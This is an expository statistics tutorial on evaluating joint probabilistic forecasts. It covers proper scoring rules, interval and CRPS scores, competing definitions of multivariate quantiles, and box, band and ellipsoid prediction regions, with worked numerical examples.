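# How to evaluate probabilistic forecasts of several quantities at once: prediction regions and scoring rules

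## Scoring a forecast of one quantity

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed or next quarter's inflation. A multivariate probabilistic forecast does this for several quantities at once, such as the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices or the wind at every turbine site in a region. It is a joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of all combinations of values. Weather services, central banks, epidemiologists and power traders use probabilistic forecasts and want to know afterwards how good they were. These forecasts are hard to evaluate because each one is a distribution, but we observe only one value or combination of values, never the true distribution. Most methods for evaluating joint forecasts extend tools that statisticians built for a single quantity.

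### The forms a forecast can take

The fullest form of forecast is a density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range. The cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome is at most $x$, carries the same information. Often neither has a formula. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) distinguishes forecasts with a known formula from forecasts that consist of simulated values. For instance, a weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member.

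A forecaster can also report quantiles instead of the whole distribution. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\tau$, and a central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for 23 quantiles: the median and the endpoints of eleven central intervals. Earlier influenza contests had instead used probabilities for fixed bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that sensible bins are hard to fix in advance for a new epidemic, because case numbers vary so much between places and weeks. Some scores need a density, however, and can't be computed from quantiles alone.

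### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and what happens. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, and it depends on the forecast alone. The simplest check of calibration compares coverage, the share of observations that fall inside the forecast intervals, with the stated (nominal) level. Out of 1,000 intervals at the 90% level, about 900 should contain the outcome.

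Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who issues the same distribution every day, taken from the historical record, will have good coverage but provide no information specific to tomorrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a principle that most of the field has since adopted.

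The probability integral transform (PIT) gives a finer check than coverage. It is the value of the forecast's distribution function at the outcome, $F(y)$. If the forecast is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the outcome is 2, the PIT is 0.977, because 97.7% of the forecast probability lies below 2. When the forecasts are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat. If the histogram is not flat, its shape suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 standard normal outcomes and paired them with wrong forecasts. The histogram sloped when the forecast was centred at 0.5, was U-shaped when the forecast's standard deviation was 0.75 (too narrow), and was hump-shaped when it was 2 (too wide). For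 an ensemble, the rank of the outcome among the members can be used in the same way.

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are right, though. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each of 10,000 rounds began with a random number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, representing today's state of the atmosphere. The outcome then came from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew $\mu$ and issued exactly that distribution. The climatological one ignored $\mu$ and always issued the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused one blended the right distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The last, named after an example by Hamill, picked at random among three wrong forecasts, one too high, one too low and one too wide. All four PIT histograms looked flat and the forecasters' intervals had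 nearly the same coverage, so only the interval widths separated them.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Here the sharpest forecaster is also the right one, consistent with the principle, but this is not guaranteed. Gneiting and colleagues offered the principle as a conjecture and constructed forecasts that meet the PIT condition yet have a smaller average variance than the true distributions. Choosing the narrowest forecast with a flat histogram can therefore mean choosing the wrong one. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, report Tsyplakov's objection that "calibration" in the principle is too vague, and that the principle holds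 only under a stricter definition.

### Proper scores and why improper ones mislead

A scoring rule $S(F, y)$ gives the forecast $F$ a penalty once the outcome $y$ arrives, and it judges calibration and sharpness together. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F, G.$$

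A score is strictly proper if every forecast other than $G$ has a higher expected score. Propriety means that forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. The sign of a score is a matter of convention. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, whereas most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats them as penalties. From here on, lower scores are better.

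A score can seem to penalize both error and vagueness and still be improper. One example is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, plus the forecast variance. If the true variance is $\sigma^2$, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of $\sigma^2$ for the error and another $\sigma^2$ for the forecast variance. A forecaster who puts all probability on the true mean, and so pretends to have no uncertainty, expects only $\sigma^2$, half the honest forecaster's penalty. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a criterion statisticians had used for choosing between models has this flaw.

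Gneiting and Raftery also showed the effect of improper scores on real data. They used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, made 48 hours ahead by a five-member ensemble covering the Pacific Northwest of North America. The ensemble was overconfident, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a typical spread of only 2.13. They replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution around its mean, multiplied the ensemble's standard deviation by a factor $r$, and found the $r$ that gave the best result under each score. For four proper scores, the best $r$ was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecasts. For two improper scores, the forecast density at the outcome and the forecast probability of pressure within one millibar of the outcome, the best $r$ was 0.05 and 0.02, which narrowed the already overconfident forecasts until they were almost certain.

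### Matching the score to the question

When the forecaster reports only a summary of the distribution, the score has to fit that summary. A summary is elicitable if, under some scoring function, reporting it gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. The mean is elicitable because it minimizes expected squared error. Quantiles are elicitable too.

The variance alone is not, and the reason is short. A quantity that is certainly 0 has variance 0, and so does one that is certainly 1. If some scoring function made the true variance the best report, "0" would be best in both cases. It would then also be best for a coin flip between the two, since the expected penalty for the coin flip is just the average of the other two. But the variance of the coin flip is 1/4. (The mean and variance reported together are elicitable, as Pic and colleagues note.)

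Scoring a point forecast with an error measure that doesn't match the summary it reports can reverse a ranking. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset value. A statistician always reported the true mean, an optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05. Under squared error the statistician scored best, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. Under absolute error the pessimist scored slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because absolute error is the score for the median, which in this skewed distribution is less than half the mean that the statistician reported.

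### Pinball loss and the interval scores

The usual score for a quantile is the pinball loss. For a reported quantile $q$ at level $\tau$,

$$\mathrm{PL}_\tau(q,y)=(\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}-\tau)\,(q-y),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An outcome above $q$ costs $\tau$ per unit of distance, and an outcome below costs $1-\tau$. Raising $q$ slightly therefore adds $1-\tau$ per unit with probability $F(q)$ and saves $\tau$ per unit with probability $1-F(q)$. The two effects balance when $F(q)=\tau$, which is the definition of the quantile.

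An interval is a pair of quantiles. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}.$$

The 90% interval of a standard normal forecast runs from −1.645 to 1.645, so its width adds 3.29 to the score. An outcome of 2 lies 0.355 above the upper end. With $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is 20 times that distance, or 7.10, which brings the score to 10.39. An outcome inside the interval would have scored 3.29. The pinball losses of the two endpoints are 0.182 and 0.337, and their sum times $2/\alpha$ is also 10.39. This identity holds in general, and it is why the score is proper.

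Because of the factor $2/\alpha$, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting an interval narrower or wider than the one they believe. If the outcome is standard normal, the correct central 90% interval, −1.645 to 1.645, has an expected score of 4.13. Reporting −1 to 1 instead raises the expected score to 5.33, and reporting −2.5 to 2.5 raises it to 5.08.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery suggests that checking coverage and then preferring the narrower intervals is not a reliable way to compare forecasts. They tested three kinds of 95% interval for a process whose uncertainty changes from step to step, and all three covered the outcome about 95% of the time. The intervals with the smallest average width, 3.79, scored 10.64. Those built from the true quantiles at each step were wider, averaging 4.00, but had a better (lower) score of 9.55. The narrower method reduced its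 average width by shrinking its interval to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. Asking forecasters for the shortest interval with the right coverage does not solve this either. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the shortest interval is not elicitable for practically relevant classes of distributions, while the central interval is.

With several intervals and a median $m$, one can combine the scores. The weighted interval score for $K$ intervals, in its usual weighting, is

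$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right),$$

which equals twice the average pinball loss over the $2K+1$ reported quantiles. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. It gives credit for near misses. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, the observed count is 190, far above two forecasts with means of 60 and 80. The second gets the better score, 87.8 against 103.9, although the first is wider and gave the value 190 itself a higher probability. For planning hospital beds that seems the right verdict, since the second forecast would have prompted more preparation.

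### The continuous ranked probability score

Adding more and more evenly spaced quantiles leads to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the standard strictly proper score for a full distribution of one quantity:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 \mathrm{PL}_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau),y\big)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx.$$

The first form is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. The second form takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$ and integrates it over all thresholds $x$. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 2, the CRPS is 1.45. The 23 quantiles of the Forecast Hub give a lower weighted interval score of 1.28 for the same forecast and outcome, because their levels are more closely spaced in the tails. The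 weighted interval score approximates the CRPS well enough to rank forecasts that all use the same levels, but one team's CRPS is not comparable with another's weighted interval score.

A third form suits ensembles:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the second subtracts half the average distance between members. With members 0, 1 and 2 and an outcome of 3, the first term is 2, the second is 0.44 (each member also counts as paired with itself), and the score is 1.56. A single point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is simply the absolute error. Replacing these distances on a line with distances in space yields the energy score for several outcomes.

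The CRPS also distinguishes the four forecasters with the flat histograms. The ideal forecaster scores 0.56, Hamill's 0.61, the unfocused one 0.63 and the climatological one 0.78.

### Two outcomes: a running example

The smallest case with more than one quantity has two outcomes, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Let each be standard normal, and let the pair follow a joint normal distribution. What remains open is how they move together. The covariance measures this as the average product of their deviations from their means,

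$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathbb E\big[(Y_1-\mu_1)(Y_2-\mu_2)\big],$$

which is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Dividing by both standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the units. Both standard deviations are 1 here, so covariance and correlation coincide.

In one version of the example, the correlation is 0, so learning that $Y_1 = 2$ doesn't change the forecast for $Y_2$. In the other, the correlation is 0.8, and learning that $Y_1 = 2$ changes the forecast for $Y_2$ to a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. But the marginal distributions, those of each outcome alone, are standard normal in both versions, so we can't distinguish the versions by applying the scores and checks above to one outcome at a time.

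## Why quantile intervals do not carry over to several outcomes

A forecaster who issues a 90% interval for one outcome could try to extend it to a pair in two ways. The first is to use quantiles of the pair itself, but quantiles require an order, and points in a plane have no natural one. The second is to give each outcome its own interval and present the two together. However, the coverage of each interval does not determine how often both contain their outcomes, and scoring the outcomes separately does not test the forecast of their dependence. Statisticians have proposed several replacements for the quantile, but each lacks some useful property of the original.

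### Points in a plane have no natural order

The definition of a quantile depends on what it means for one value to be below another. This is clear for single numbers, because one of any two different numbers is smaller. But neither of the points (1, 3) and (2, 0) is clearly below the other, since the first is lower in one coordinate and higher in the other. Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d*, describe finding a substitute order as a problem that had been open for more than half a century.

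The joint distribution function looks like a way around this. It gives every point $(x_1,x_2)$ a number between 0 and 1,

$$F(x_1,x_2)=P(Y_1\le x_1,\;Y_2\le x_2),$$

so one could call a point a 90% quantile if $F$ equals 0.9 there. But many points qualify. In the running example with correlation 0, $F$ is the product of two normal distribution functions. It equals 0.9 (up to rounding) at (1.63, 1.63), at (1.40, 2.04), at (2.04, 1.40) and along a whole curve through them. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) plots two such points for the same level. Singha (2023), in *Extremal behaviour and convergence rates for sample-based geometric quantiles*, makes the general point that inverting a joint distribution function yields a set, which is hard to interpret as a quantile.

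Suppose we accept the curve and take everything on its lower side, where $F$ is at most 0.9. This region does not hold 90% of the probability either. The calculation is easiest for two independent outcomes $U_1$ and $U_2$ that are uniform between 0 and 1, so that $F(u_1,u_2)=u_1u_2$. If $U_1\le t$, which has probability $t$, the product is at most $t$ whatever $U_2$ is. If $U_1$ takes a larger value $u$, the product is at most $t$ only when $U_2\le t/u$. Together,

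$$P(U_1U_2\le t)=t+\int_t^1\frac{t}{u}\,du=t-t\ln t .$$

At $t=0.9$ this is $0.9-0.9\ln 0.9=0.995$, so the supposed 90% region contains 99.5% of outcomes. The running example at correlation 0 has the same coverage, because converting uniform outcomes into normal ones doesn't change the value of $F$ at the outcome.

The function $K(t)=P(F(Y_1,Y_2)\le t)$ is the Kendall distribution. For a single outcome, $K(t)=t$, which is why a calibrated forecast has a flat PIT histogram. For two outcomes, $K$ depends on how they move together. If one outcome is an increasing function of the other, $K(0.9)$ is 0.9. If it is a decreasing function, $F$ is 0 at every outcome that can occur, so $K(0.9)$ is 1. One can choose $t$ so that $K(t)=0.9$ for a particular joint distribution (about 0.588 for independent outcomes), but that level is wrong when the dependence changes.

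The region is also lopsided because it includes every point where either outcome is very low, however extreme. It changes if a trader counts losses instead of gains. Hallin and colleagues, citing earlier work by Genest and Rivest, conclude that the quantile function derived from $F$ "does not mean much". *Multivariate quantile regression* (2025) still uses the joint distribution function and reports quantile curves built from a series of ordinary quantile regressions. These curves describe how the joint function changes with the predictors, but they don't solve the problem of coverage.

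### Coverage does not combine

If ten outcomes are independent and each has a correct 90% interval, all ten intervals hold with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. For the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices the figure would be 8%. Neighbouring hours are not independent, of course, and in general we can only bound the joint coverage. For $d$ intervals that each miss with probability $\alpha$,

$$\max(0,\,1-d\alpha)\;\le\;P(\text{all hold})\;\le\;1-\alpha .$$

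The upper bound holds because the intervals cannot all contain their outcomes more often than any single interval does. The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate miss probabilities.

| Number of 90% intervals | Lowest joint coverage | If independent | Highest joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
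| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 24 | 0% | 8% | 90% |

Ten intervals that each have 90% coverage can have joint coverage anywhere from zero to 90%, so an evaluator who has confirmed the coverage of each one still knows very little about joint coverage. If all ten miss on the same days, joint coverage is 90%. If no two ever miss on the same day, exactly one misses every day, and joint coverage is zero.

In the running example, both 90% intervals contain their outcomes with probability 81% at correlation 0. At correlation 0.8, both intervals miss with probability 5%, compared with 1% under independence, which raises joint coverage to 85%. Joint coverage is also 85% at correlation −0.8, because reversing the sign of $Y_2$ leaves its interval unchanged. Joint coverage therefore does not show whether the outcomes tend to rise together or move in opposite directions. A forecaster can widen the intervals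 until they jointly cover 90%, but the amount of widening needed depends on how the outcomes are related.

### Single-outcome scores cannot detect dependence

Suppose two joint forecasts $F$ and $G$ have the same marginal distributions, $F_i=G_i$ for every outcome $i$. Let $S$ be the pinball loss, the interval score, the CRPS or any other score for one outcome. Then

$$S(F_i,y_i)=S(G_i,y_i)\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } y,$$
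$$\text{so}\quad \sum_i S(F_i,y_i)=\sum_i S(G_i,y_i).$$

The totals are equal for every possible observation, so we cannot use them to tell the two forecasts apart, however much data we collect. Adding up strictly proper scores for the single outcomes gives a score for the joint distribution that is proper but not strictly proper.

If the observation in the running example is (2, −2), the forecasts with correlations 0.8 and −0.8 both get a CRPS of 1.45 and an interval score of 10.39 on each outcome. Yet the second forecast's density at this point is about 50 million times the first's. The difference between the forecasts also matters for decisions. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the deviations of demand in two cities that share a power station, the operator cares about their sum. The probability that the sum exceeds 3 is 5.7% under the first forecast and about one in a million under the second.

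Correlation is only one form of dependence. In *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, Kanazawa (2025) plots three sets of 300 points with the same marginal distributions but clearly different joint distributions, and warns that ignoring such differences can severely undermine decisions.

The power station example also suggests a remedy. The sum is a single quantity with ordinary quantiles, and these differ between the two forecasts. Looking at the outcomes one at a time shows the joint distribution only along its two axes, but other directions reveal the dependence. Kanazawa's method relies on Cramér and Wold's theorem that the distributions along all directions together determine the joint distribution.

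### Ordering from the centre outward

Most modern definitions of a multivariate quantile order points by how far they lie from the centre, rather than by which points lie below others. Central intervals already do this in one dimension. The central 90% interval extends outward from the median and covers the same outcomes if we reverse their sign. Hallin and Konen (2024), in *Multivariate Quantiles*, use these intervals as the model for quantile regions in higher dimensions. The intervals are nested, so the 50% interval lies inside the 90% one. Changing the units only converts the endpoints, and the interval of order $\tau$ contains probability $\tau$ whatever the distribution is.

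Hallin and Konen consider this last property essential. They ask what use an interquartile region would be if it contained 50% of the probability under one distribution, 60% under another and 70% under a third. The main proposals differ in which of the three properties they keep.

### Directional quantiles and halfspace depth

Projecting the outcomes onto a direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, produces a single number with ordinary quantiles. In the diagonal direction, where both outcomes rise equally, the 95% quantile in the running example is 2.21 at correlation 0.8 and 0.74 at correlation −0.8. A straight line through that quantile, perpendicular to the direction, cuts off the outer 5% of the probability. The points that no such cut removes, in any direction, form a region around the centre.

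Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman (2010), in *Multivariate Quantiles and Multiple-Output Regression Quantiles*, use a variant in which the line may tilt. They treat $u$ as the vertical axis and fit the line by quantile regression, which minimizes the expected pinball loss of the vertical distances. The side below the line still has probability exactly $\tau$. A sample produces only finitely many lines, so linear programming can find the region exactly. They could compute it in five dimensions with a few hundred observations.

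Both versions lead to the same region, which statisticians already knew as the set of points with Tukey halfspace depth of at least $\tau$. Hallin, Paindaveine and Šiman proved this for the intersection of their half-planes. The halfspace depth of a point is the smallest probability on one side of any line (in higher dimensions, any hyperplane) through that point, so central points have greater depth than remote ones. With one outcome, the depth of $x$ is the smaller of $F(x)$ and $1-F(x)$, and the points with depth of at least 0.05 form the central 90% interval.

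These regions are nested and convex, and they keep their meaning under any change of units. They even remain the same regions if the forecaster replaces two outcomes with their sum and difference. The cost is the probability content. Each cut removes only 5%, but the cuts in all directions together remove more. For two independent standard normal outcomes, the points with depth of at least 0.05 form a disc of radius 1.645, which has probability

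$$1-e^{-1.645^2/2}=0.74 .$$

The figure is also 74% at correlation 0.8, because a change of coordinates turns one case into the other. But it is 67% for two independent uniform outcomes and about 1% for ten independent normal outcomes. Hallin and Mordant (2021), in *On the Finite-Sample Performance of Measure Transportation-Based Multivariate Rank Tests*, object that a depth contour is hard to interpret as a quantile contour when the probability it encloses varies so much with the distribution.

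This defect is easily fixed by labelling each region by the probability it contains instead of by its depth, but the regions are still convex. Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2014), in *Monge-Kantorovich Depth, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs*, drew 9,999 points from a banana-shaped distribution and computed the depth contours. The contours enclosed the hollow of the banana, and the deepest point lay close to the edge of the data. For outcomes that follow a curved pattern, a forecaster's region would therefore include many combinations that hardly ever occur.

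### Geometric quantiles

Chaudhuri introduced geometric quantiles, also called spatial quantiles, in 1996. They extend the fact that a quantile minimizes an expected penalty. For one outcome, the quantile at level $\alpha$ minimizes $\mathbb E|Y-q|-(2\alpha-1)q$, which is the pinball loss in another form. Chaudhuri replaced the absolute value with ordinary distance, and the number $2\alpha-1$ with a vector $v$ shorter than 1:

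$$q(v)=\arg\min_q\;\mathbb E\big[\|Y-q\|-\|Y\|\big]-\langle v,q\rangle .$$

$\langle v,q\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates. Subtracting $\|Y\|$ ensures that the expectation exists and doesn't affect the minimizer. With $v=0$ the solution is the geometric median, the point with the smallest expected distance to the outcome. A longer $v$ moves the solution outward, roughly in the direction of $v$.

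If we draw an arrow of length 1 from each possible outcome towards a point $q$, the average of the arrows equals $v$ exactly when $q=q(v)$. At the centre the arrows cancel. Far from the centre they nearly all point the same way, so their average has a length close to 1. In one dimension each arrow is +1 or −1 and their average is $2F(q)-1$, so setting it equal to $v$ gives the ordinary quantile.

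This definition yields a single point for each $v$, unless the distribution lies on one line. The regions obtained from all $v$ up to a given length are nested, and the quantiles together determine the joint distribution. *On the behavior of extreme d-dimensional spatial quantiles under minimal assumptions* (2020) attributes the success of geometric quantiles partly to the fact that they also work for many outcomes and even for outcomes that are whole curves.

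These regions do not hold exactly the probability given by their order, and they depend on the units of the outcomes. In the running example at correlation 0, the region of order 0.9 is a disc of radius 2.45 that holds 95% of the probability. As the correlation approaches 1, this falls towards 90%. We can again relabel the regions by the probability they hold, but the dependence on units is a deeper problem. The definition adds up squared differences in all coordinates, so the regions contain the same outcomes after a shift, a rotation or a common rescaling of all outcomes, but not after a change from metres per second to kilometres per hour in the wind speed alone.

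The contours can also give a misleading picture of the forecast. Singha drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution with variances 1 and 100, whose density contours are long ellipses, and the geometric contours were not even convex. For extreme quantiles the distortion follows from a formula that Singha takes from Girard and Stupfler. As the order $\tau$ approaches 1, the quantile in direction $u$ satisfies

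$$(1-\tau)\,\|q(\tau u)\|^2\;\to\;\tfrac12\big(\text{total variance}-\text{variance in direction }u\big).$$

In Singha's example, the limit is 50 along the axis with variance 1 and 0.5 along the axis with variance 100. The extreme contours therefore reach ten times as far in the direction where the outcomes vary least. They can also extend beyond any outcome the forecast allows. Singha, Kratz and Vadlamani (2026), in *Extreme Geometric Quantiles Under Minimal Assumptions, with a Connection to Tukey Depth*, proved that a sufficiently extreme geometric region contains a halfspace depth region of a related level, but this guarantee weakens as the number of outcomes grows.

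### Centre-outward quantiles from optimal transport

The newest of the three approaches starts from a reference distribution whose quantile regions are obvious. Each point has a random direction from the origin and a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a ball of radius 0.9 around the origin has probability 0.9. The approach then maps this distribution onto the forecast while roughly preserving how the points are arranged.

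In one dimension, the quantile function is the only increasing function that turns a uniform variable into one with the forecast distribution. An increasing function is the derivative of a convex function, and this description still works in several dimensions, where "increasing" has no meaning. McCann proved that essentially one gradient (the vector of partial derivatives) of a convex function carries the reference distribution to the forecast. If the variances are finite, this gradient is also the optimal transport map, which moves the probability with the smallest expected squared distance. The quantile region of order $\tau$ is the image of the ball of radius $\tau$ under this map.

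The map preserves probability, so the image of the ball with probability 0.9 has probability 0.9 under every forecast with a density. For the running example at correlation 0, this region is a disc of radius 2.15. With one outcome, it is the central interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to their banana-shaped sample, and the contours followed its curve. Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues showed that the regions are closed, connected and nested under mild conditions, for instance when the forecast covers a convex set and its density there is neither zero nor infinite on any bounded part.

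For a finite sample, such as an ensemble, the map becomes a matching problem. We place as many grid points as there are members on concentric circles in the unit disc, then pair each member with its own grid point in the way that minimizes the total squared distance. A member's rank is the position of its circle, counting outward from the centre. The algorithms that Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues used could handle 20,000 points in two dimensions.

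These regions have exact content but are not fully invariant to units. Chernozhukov and colleagues gave up that requirement deliberately, together with convexity. The regions follow shifts and rotations, but rescaling one outcome changes the optimal pairings, and with them the ranking of the members. The reference distribution must also be chosen. Several statisticians prefer a uniform distribution on a cube, but Hallin and Mordant point out that the result then depends even on rotations. They also call the choice of grid somewhat arbitrary. Its effect vanishes in very large samples but not in small ones, which is a drawback for ensembles of modest size. According to *The Influence Function of Transport-based Quantiles* (2026), recent proofs show that these quantiles can tolerate a large share of corrupted data under suitable conditions, but their response to a small contamination had not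 yet been studied systematically.

### Is one definition enough?

Hallin and Mordant argue that centre-outward quantiles solve the problem because they are the first to have all the properties that make ranks and quantiles useful in one dimension. They treat exact probability content as the most important property, and call a quantile of order $\tau$ "totally meaningless" if its actual level can be anything larger or smaller than $\tau$. Much of their case concerns statistical tests. A rank-based test is valid without knowledge of the underlying distribution only if the ranks behave the same way under every distribution, and depth and geometric ranks do not meet all of Hallin and Mordant's requirements.

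Hlubinka and Šiman (2020), who work with elliptical quantile regions, take the opposite view in *Parametric Elliptical Regression Quantiles*. They hold that dozens of proposals exist because no single concept can have all the attractive properties of the one-dimensional quantile. They offer no proof, but centre-outward quantiles seem to support the claim, since they lack the invariance to units that depth regions have. The disagreement is largely about which properties matter. Someone testing whether two samples differ needs exact levels and can choose the units once, but someone comparing forecasts of temperature and wind speed would want the same result after converting the wind speed to knots.

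An evaluator may also want the region to be small, which none of the three definitions aims for. Braun, Jordan and Bach (2026) note in *Super-Level-Set Regression* that directional and centre-outward contours often fail to enclose the places where the probability is most concentrated. If a forecast has two clusters of likely outcomes with little between them, a connected region that includes both must also include part of the gap. For many purposes the forecaster needs only a set that contains the outcome with a stated probability, not an ordering of all points. Infinitely many such sets exist, and they differ in shape and size.

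## Building a joint prediction region: boxes, ellipsoids and density regions

A 90% prediction region is a set of joint outcomes that should contain the observation nine times out of ten. Forecasters mostly use boxes, ellipsoids and highest density regions. They can build any of these from an ensemble or from a Gaussian forecast, which consists of a mean for each outcome and a covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. All three can have the right coverage if the forecast is right, but they differ in size and in how much of the dependence between the outcomes they show.

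### Boxes

A box gives each outcome its own interval and contains the observation only if every interval contains its outcome. The simplest way to reach a joint level of $1-\alpha$ with $d$ outcomes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted miss probability $\alpha$ equally among the intervals, so each has level $1-\alpha/d$. The lower bound on joint coverage then guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the dependence between the outcomes. In the running example, each interval has a level of 95% and runs from −1.960 to 1.960, so the box's area is $3.920^2=15.37$. Its actual coverage is 90.25% at correlation 0 and 92% at correlation 0.8.

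The correction widens the intervals as the number of outcomes grows. For the next day's 24 hourly prices, each interval needs a level of 99.6%, which for a Gaussian forecast means 2.87 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Computing these intervals from an ensemble requires the 0.2% and 99.8% quantiles for every hour. An ensemble with fewer than about 480 members is too small to provide them, because each member makes up more than 0.2% of the ensemble.

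A simultaneous band avoids both problems. For each member, the forecaster takes the deviation from the ensemble mean in every outcome, divides it by that outcome's standard deviation, and keeps only the largest absolute value:

$$M=\max_{i}\frac{|X_i-\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}.$$

The 90% quantile of $M$ over all members is a common multiplier $c$, and the interval for outcome $i$ runs from $\mu_i-c\,\sigma_i$ to $\mu_i+c\,\sigma_i$, so 90% of the members lie entirely inside the band. With a Gaussian forecast, the forecaster can simulate as many members as needed. In the running example, $c$ is 1.949 at correlation 0 and 1.846 at correlation 0.8. If all 24 hourly prices were perfectly correlated, $c$ would be 1.645 instead of Bonferroni's 2.87. The band's width therefore reflects the dependence between outcomes, but the band is still a box, so it can't exclude an unlikely combination of individually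 ordinary values.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid can exclude such combinations. It contains all points within a fixed Mahalanobis distance of the centre $\mu$, which is usually the forecast mean. The square of this distance is

$$D^2(y)=(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. With a single outcome, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, $D$ also takes account of the correlations, so a deviation counts for more if it goes against the usual pattern. For the running example with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

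$$D^2(y)=\frac{y_1^2-2\rho\,y_1y_2+y_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The last step is to choose $r^2$, the largest permitted value of $D^2$. If the forecast is Gaussian and correct, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables. For two outcomes, its 90% quantile is $-2\ln 0.1=4.605$. If the forecasts are not Gaussian or not fully trustworthy, the forecaster can compute $D^2$ for past forecasts and their observations and use the empirical 90% quantile instead. For an ensemble forecast, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the members.

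The volume of the ellipsoid is

$$V=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\;r^{d}\,\sqrt{\det\Sigma}.$$

The fraction is the volume of a ball of radius 1 ($\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial). For two outcomes it equals $\pi$. The determinant $\det\Sigma$ shrinks as the outcomes become more strongly correlated. At correlation 0 the determinant is 1, so the area is $\pi\times 4.605=14.47$. At correlation 0.8 the determinant is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, so the area is $0.6\times 14.47=8.68$.

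| 90% region in the running example | Area at correlation 0 | Area at correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box | 15.37 | 15.37 |
| Simultaneous band | 15.19 | 13.6 |
| Ellipse | 14.47 | 8.68 |

A point can lie inside both 90% marginal intervals, which run from −1.645 to 1.645, and still fall outside the ellipse. At correlation 0.8, the point (1, −1) has a $D^2$ of 10, more than twice the limit of 4.605, because the two outcomes rarely differ by so much. A point can also lie outside both intervals but inside the ellipse, as (1.7, 1.7) does with a $D^2$ of 3.2.

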